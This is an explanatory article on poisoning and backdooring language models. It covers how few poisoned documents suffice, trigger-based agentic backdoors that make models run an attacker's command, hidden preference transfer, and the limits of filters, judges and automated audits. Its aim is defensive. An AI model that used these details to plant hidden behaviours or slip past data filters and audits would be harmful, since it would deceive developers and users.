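Ordinary filters catch some poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack in which a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, but its designers had not tried to disguise the texts. Rewriting web text with a language model before training can also help. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison that relied on unnatural strings but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

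All these tests used pipelines from open projects. Commercial developers may filter their data differently.

### How many documents are enough?

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the percentage of the corpus that the attacker controls. On that view, larger models are safer because they train on more data, so the attacker has to supply more poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

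The backdoor worked about equally well at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work with 100. When models were trained on the usual amount of data for their size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This is a problem for a filter that removes a fixed percentage. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus contains about 260 million documents. A filter that removes the most suspicious 5% discards 13 million of them, too many to check by hand. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, only one in 52,000 discarded documents is poisoned. If the corpus grows and the poison is no more unusual than before, the filter catches the same share of the poison and discards more clean text.

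An imperfect filter can still work, though. Suppose it catches each poisoned document with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. If the attacker plants 250, there is a 92% chance that at least one survives, but on average only two or three do, far fewer than the 100 that failed. For an average of 250 to survive, the attacker would have to plant about 25,000. If the filter caught only 80%, the attacker would need to plant just 1,250.

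The assumption of independence favours the defender, because an attacker can test documents against a published filter and plant only those that pass.

### Does the poison survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor from 250 documents survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their smaller experiments suggest that it might not. They gave another model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that taught the model to answer in English, even when the question was in German, almost eliminated it. But those examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a defender usually doesn't know what that behaviour is.

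Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make a model run an attacker's command. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave each finished model 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt included the attacker's command.

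When the trigger was a kind of folder name that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks with the largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it succeeded on 10.5% and 2.1% respectively. Without a trigger, the models behaved normally, and their results on standard tests of ability were no different from those of clean models.

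Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, because the attack uses little of it and the most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose. Their own results are more encouraging for filters. With the rare trigger and 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of tasks in one of the runs. It succeeded on 0.8% with a tenth of that poison, and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of the original number. A filter that removed 90% of the poison at random would therefore have stopped most of the attack. This comparison rests on one model at each poison level, and they didn't repeat it with the more dangerous trigger.

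It is also unclear whether more of the poison's effect survives in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues used poison that made models prefer one company to another. They found that about 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. The experiments differ in the hidden behaviour, the models and the fine-tuning data, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

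### Phantom Transfer

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a language model to read every example, and Draganov and colleagues tested whether this is enough to catch poisoned ones. Their datasets are based on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. The poisoned answers came from a model that favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom, but the researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. One example from the pro-UK dataset converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Models trained on these answers learned to write concisely, as intended, but also came to favour the target.

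The researchers tried 11 defences that act on the data:

- random removal of 10% of the examples, as a control;
- two filters that look for unusually frequent words, one of which had a clean version of the dataset for comparison;
- two language-model judges, one of which knew the target and how the attack worked;
- paraphrasing of every answer by another model;
- Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector;
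- a classifier trained on labelled examples of the actual poison.

They asked each trained model 50 questions, such as which country it liked best. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target. Each cell lists the figure without a defence, then with the fully informed judge, then with paraphrasing.

| Model trained on the data | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
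| GPT-4.1 | 80 / 66 / 44 | 84 / 64 / 60 | 16 / 22 / 8 | 44 / 56 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66 / 46 / 32 | 76 / 68 / 24 | 65 / 55 / 22 | 46 / 32 / 52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62 / 52 / 46 | 92 / 96 / 70 | 18 / 14 / 8 | 34 / 46 / 30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 42 / 56 / 40 | 74 / 60 / 46 | 2 / 12 / 27 | 10 / 18 / 22 |

The averages are 51% without a defence, 48% with the judge and 36% with paraphrasing. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. Small differences within the table mean little, because results varied a lot between runs. Randomly removing a tenth of the data, which should have no effect, raised OLMo-2's figure for Stalin from 2% to 35%.

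The informed judge removed at most 5.8% of any poisoned dataset, although it caught every poisoned example in two datasets from earlier attacks. The classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

Every example in the tested datasets was poisoned, which made filtering hard and may not be the case elsewhere. A filter that removed 5% of the examples left a dataset that was still entirely poisoned. Methods such as Spectral Signatures look for a suspicious minority that differs from a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean majority. In these tests, the methods also examined representations from a separate text encoder, whereas the original versions use a network trained on the suspect data.

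The attack did survive when Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and the backdoor still worked after filtering by the informed judge and after paraphrasing.

An attacker can't count on success with every target. The researchers tried 30 public figures as targets. In the largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, the rate at which the model named the target rose by more than 20 percentage points for only seven of them and didn't rise at all for another seven.

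### Many weak signals

In Phantom Transfer, each text carries a very small part of the signal, so an example such as a temperature conversion looks harmless with or without the other 51,999 examples. The attack is therefore not a case of masking, in which a poisoned point would stand out if the other poisoned points were removed.

A defender can look for such a signal by testing the dataset as a whole. Suppose a weak test flags 55% of poisoned texts and 50% of clean ones. The test is almost useless for judging a single text. But it would flag about 5,500 texts in a dataset of 10,000 poisoned texts and about 5,000 in a clean dataset of the same size, and chance typically shifts these counts by only about 50. The classifier trained on actual poison detected weak signals of this kind. When sorting texts into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, it was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared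 with 20% for guessing.

The same test fails when little of the data is poisoned. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts are poisoned, it flags about five more texts than usual. Testing whole datasets is therefore suited to detecting attacks that need a large share of the data, and wouldn't find 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. It also doesn't identify which texts to delete, so the defender would have to reject the whole dataset or use provenance records to find the supplier.

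*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also suggests checking the source of the training data. In its experiments, a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased unrelated text, and a second model trained on the paraphrases became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The increase was still 18 points when the text contradicted that preference. Removing texts about dolphins would not prevent this, but testing the model that wrote the paraphrases might reveal the preference.

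Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a method that doesn't require the defender to know the hidden trait. They assume that one model with the trait has produced several datasets for different tasks. The defender fine-tunes copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and records how the parameters change. Each task needs different skills to a different degree, but the trait should appear in every set of changes to about the same extent. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

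$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

When the directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 in a skill's direction. The skill has a larger average than the trait (6 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (16 versus 0.01), so the skill scores 0.375 and the trait scores 100.

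The defender can then exaggerate the change in that direction to identify the trait, and remove it. This worked for preferences for particular animals, with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It also fails if only one of the datasets is poisoned. The experiments used a teacher and student with the same base model, but Phantom Transfer also works between unrelated models.

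A defender can also change how the model trains. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modified form of fine-tuning, liminal training, reduced the transfer of hidden traits and kept much of the intended improvement. The amount of transfer varied between models and traits.

### Is it the number or the percentage that matters?

The fine-tuning results seem to conflict with this. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in each case 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore had little effect on the attack.

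*SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion with 161 training runs on a model that uses software tools. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never planted the backdoor reliably, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more.

In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one twice the size with the same 40% share of poisoned examples.

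The likely reason is that the attacks change the model in different ways. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean examples don't contain, so training on clean examples does little to weaken it. Phantom Transfer, in its basic form, changes the model's general preferences, and every clean example may shift those preferences back towards normal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the evidence for Phantom Transfer comes from one model, one target and two dataset sizes.

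If the explanation is right, adding clean data should weaken Phantom Transfer but not an ordinary backdoor. Draganov and colleagues weakened their attack this way, but they point out that the defender needs enough data they can trust.

### Can an audit find what the filter missed?

Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. In the simplest audit, they asked a model four questions, including what it was loyal to, and used a second model to check whether something was wrong with the answers. They repeated this several times for each model. The table shows how often the second model flagged the answers as suspicious.

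| Model | Always favours Reagan | Favours Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3-12B | 30% | 10% |

The audit flagged every model with an unconditional preference, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. It seldom identified the cause. Reagan appeared in the judge's output in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3 and none of those of the other models. For the backdoored models, the judge never identified a backdoor, and neither Reagan nor Catholicism appeared in its output.

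Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, hardly distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. With the standard instructions, it gave the models that favoured Reagan scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for behaviour that needs attention, and it gave the clean model 6.4.

An auditor who tests a model by conversing with it can find a backdoor only by happening upon the trigger. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend looking inside the model, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

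For models that run commands, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, restricting what the model may do, and asking a person to approve risky steps. These measures don't require finding the poisoned examples or guessing the trigger, because the attack has to end in a harmful command. They don't protect against attacks that only change what a model says, such as making it too favourable about a politician.
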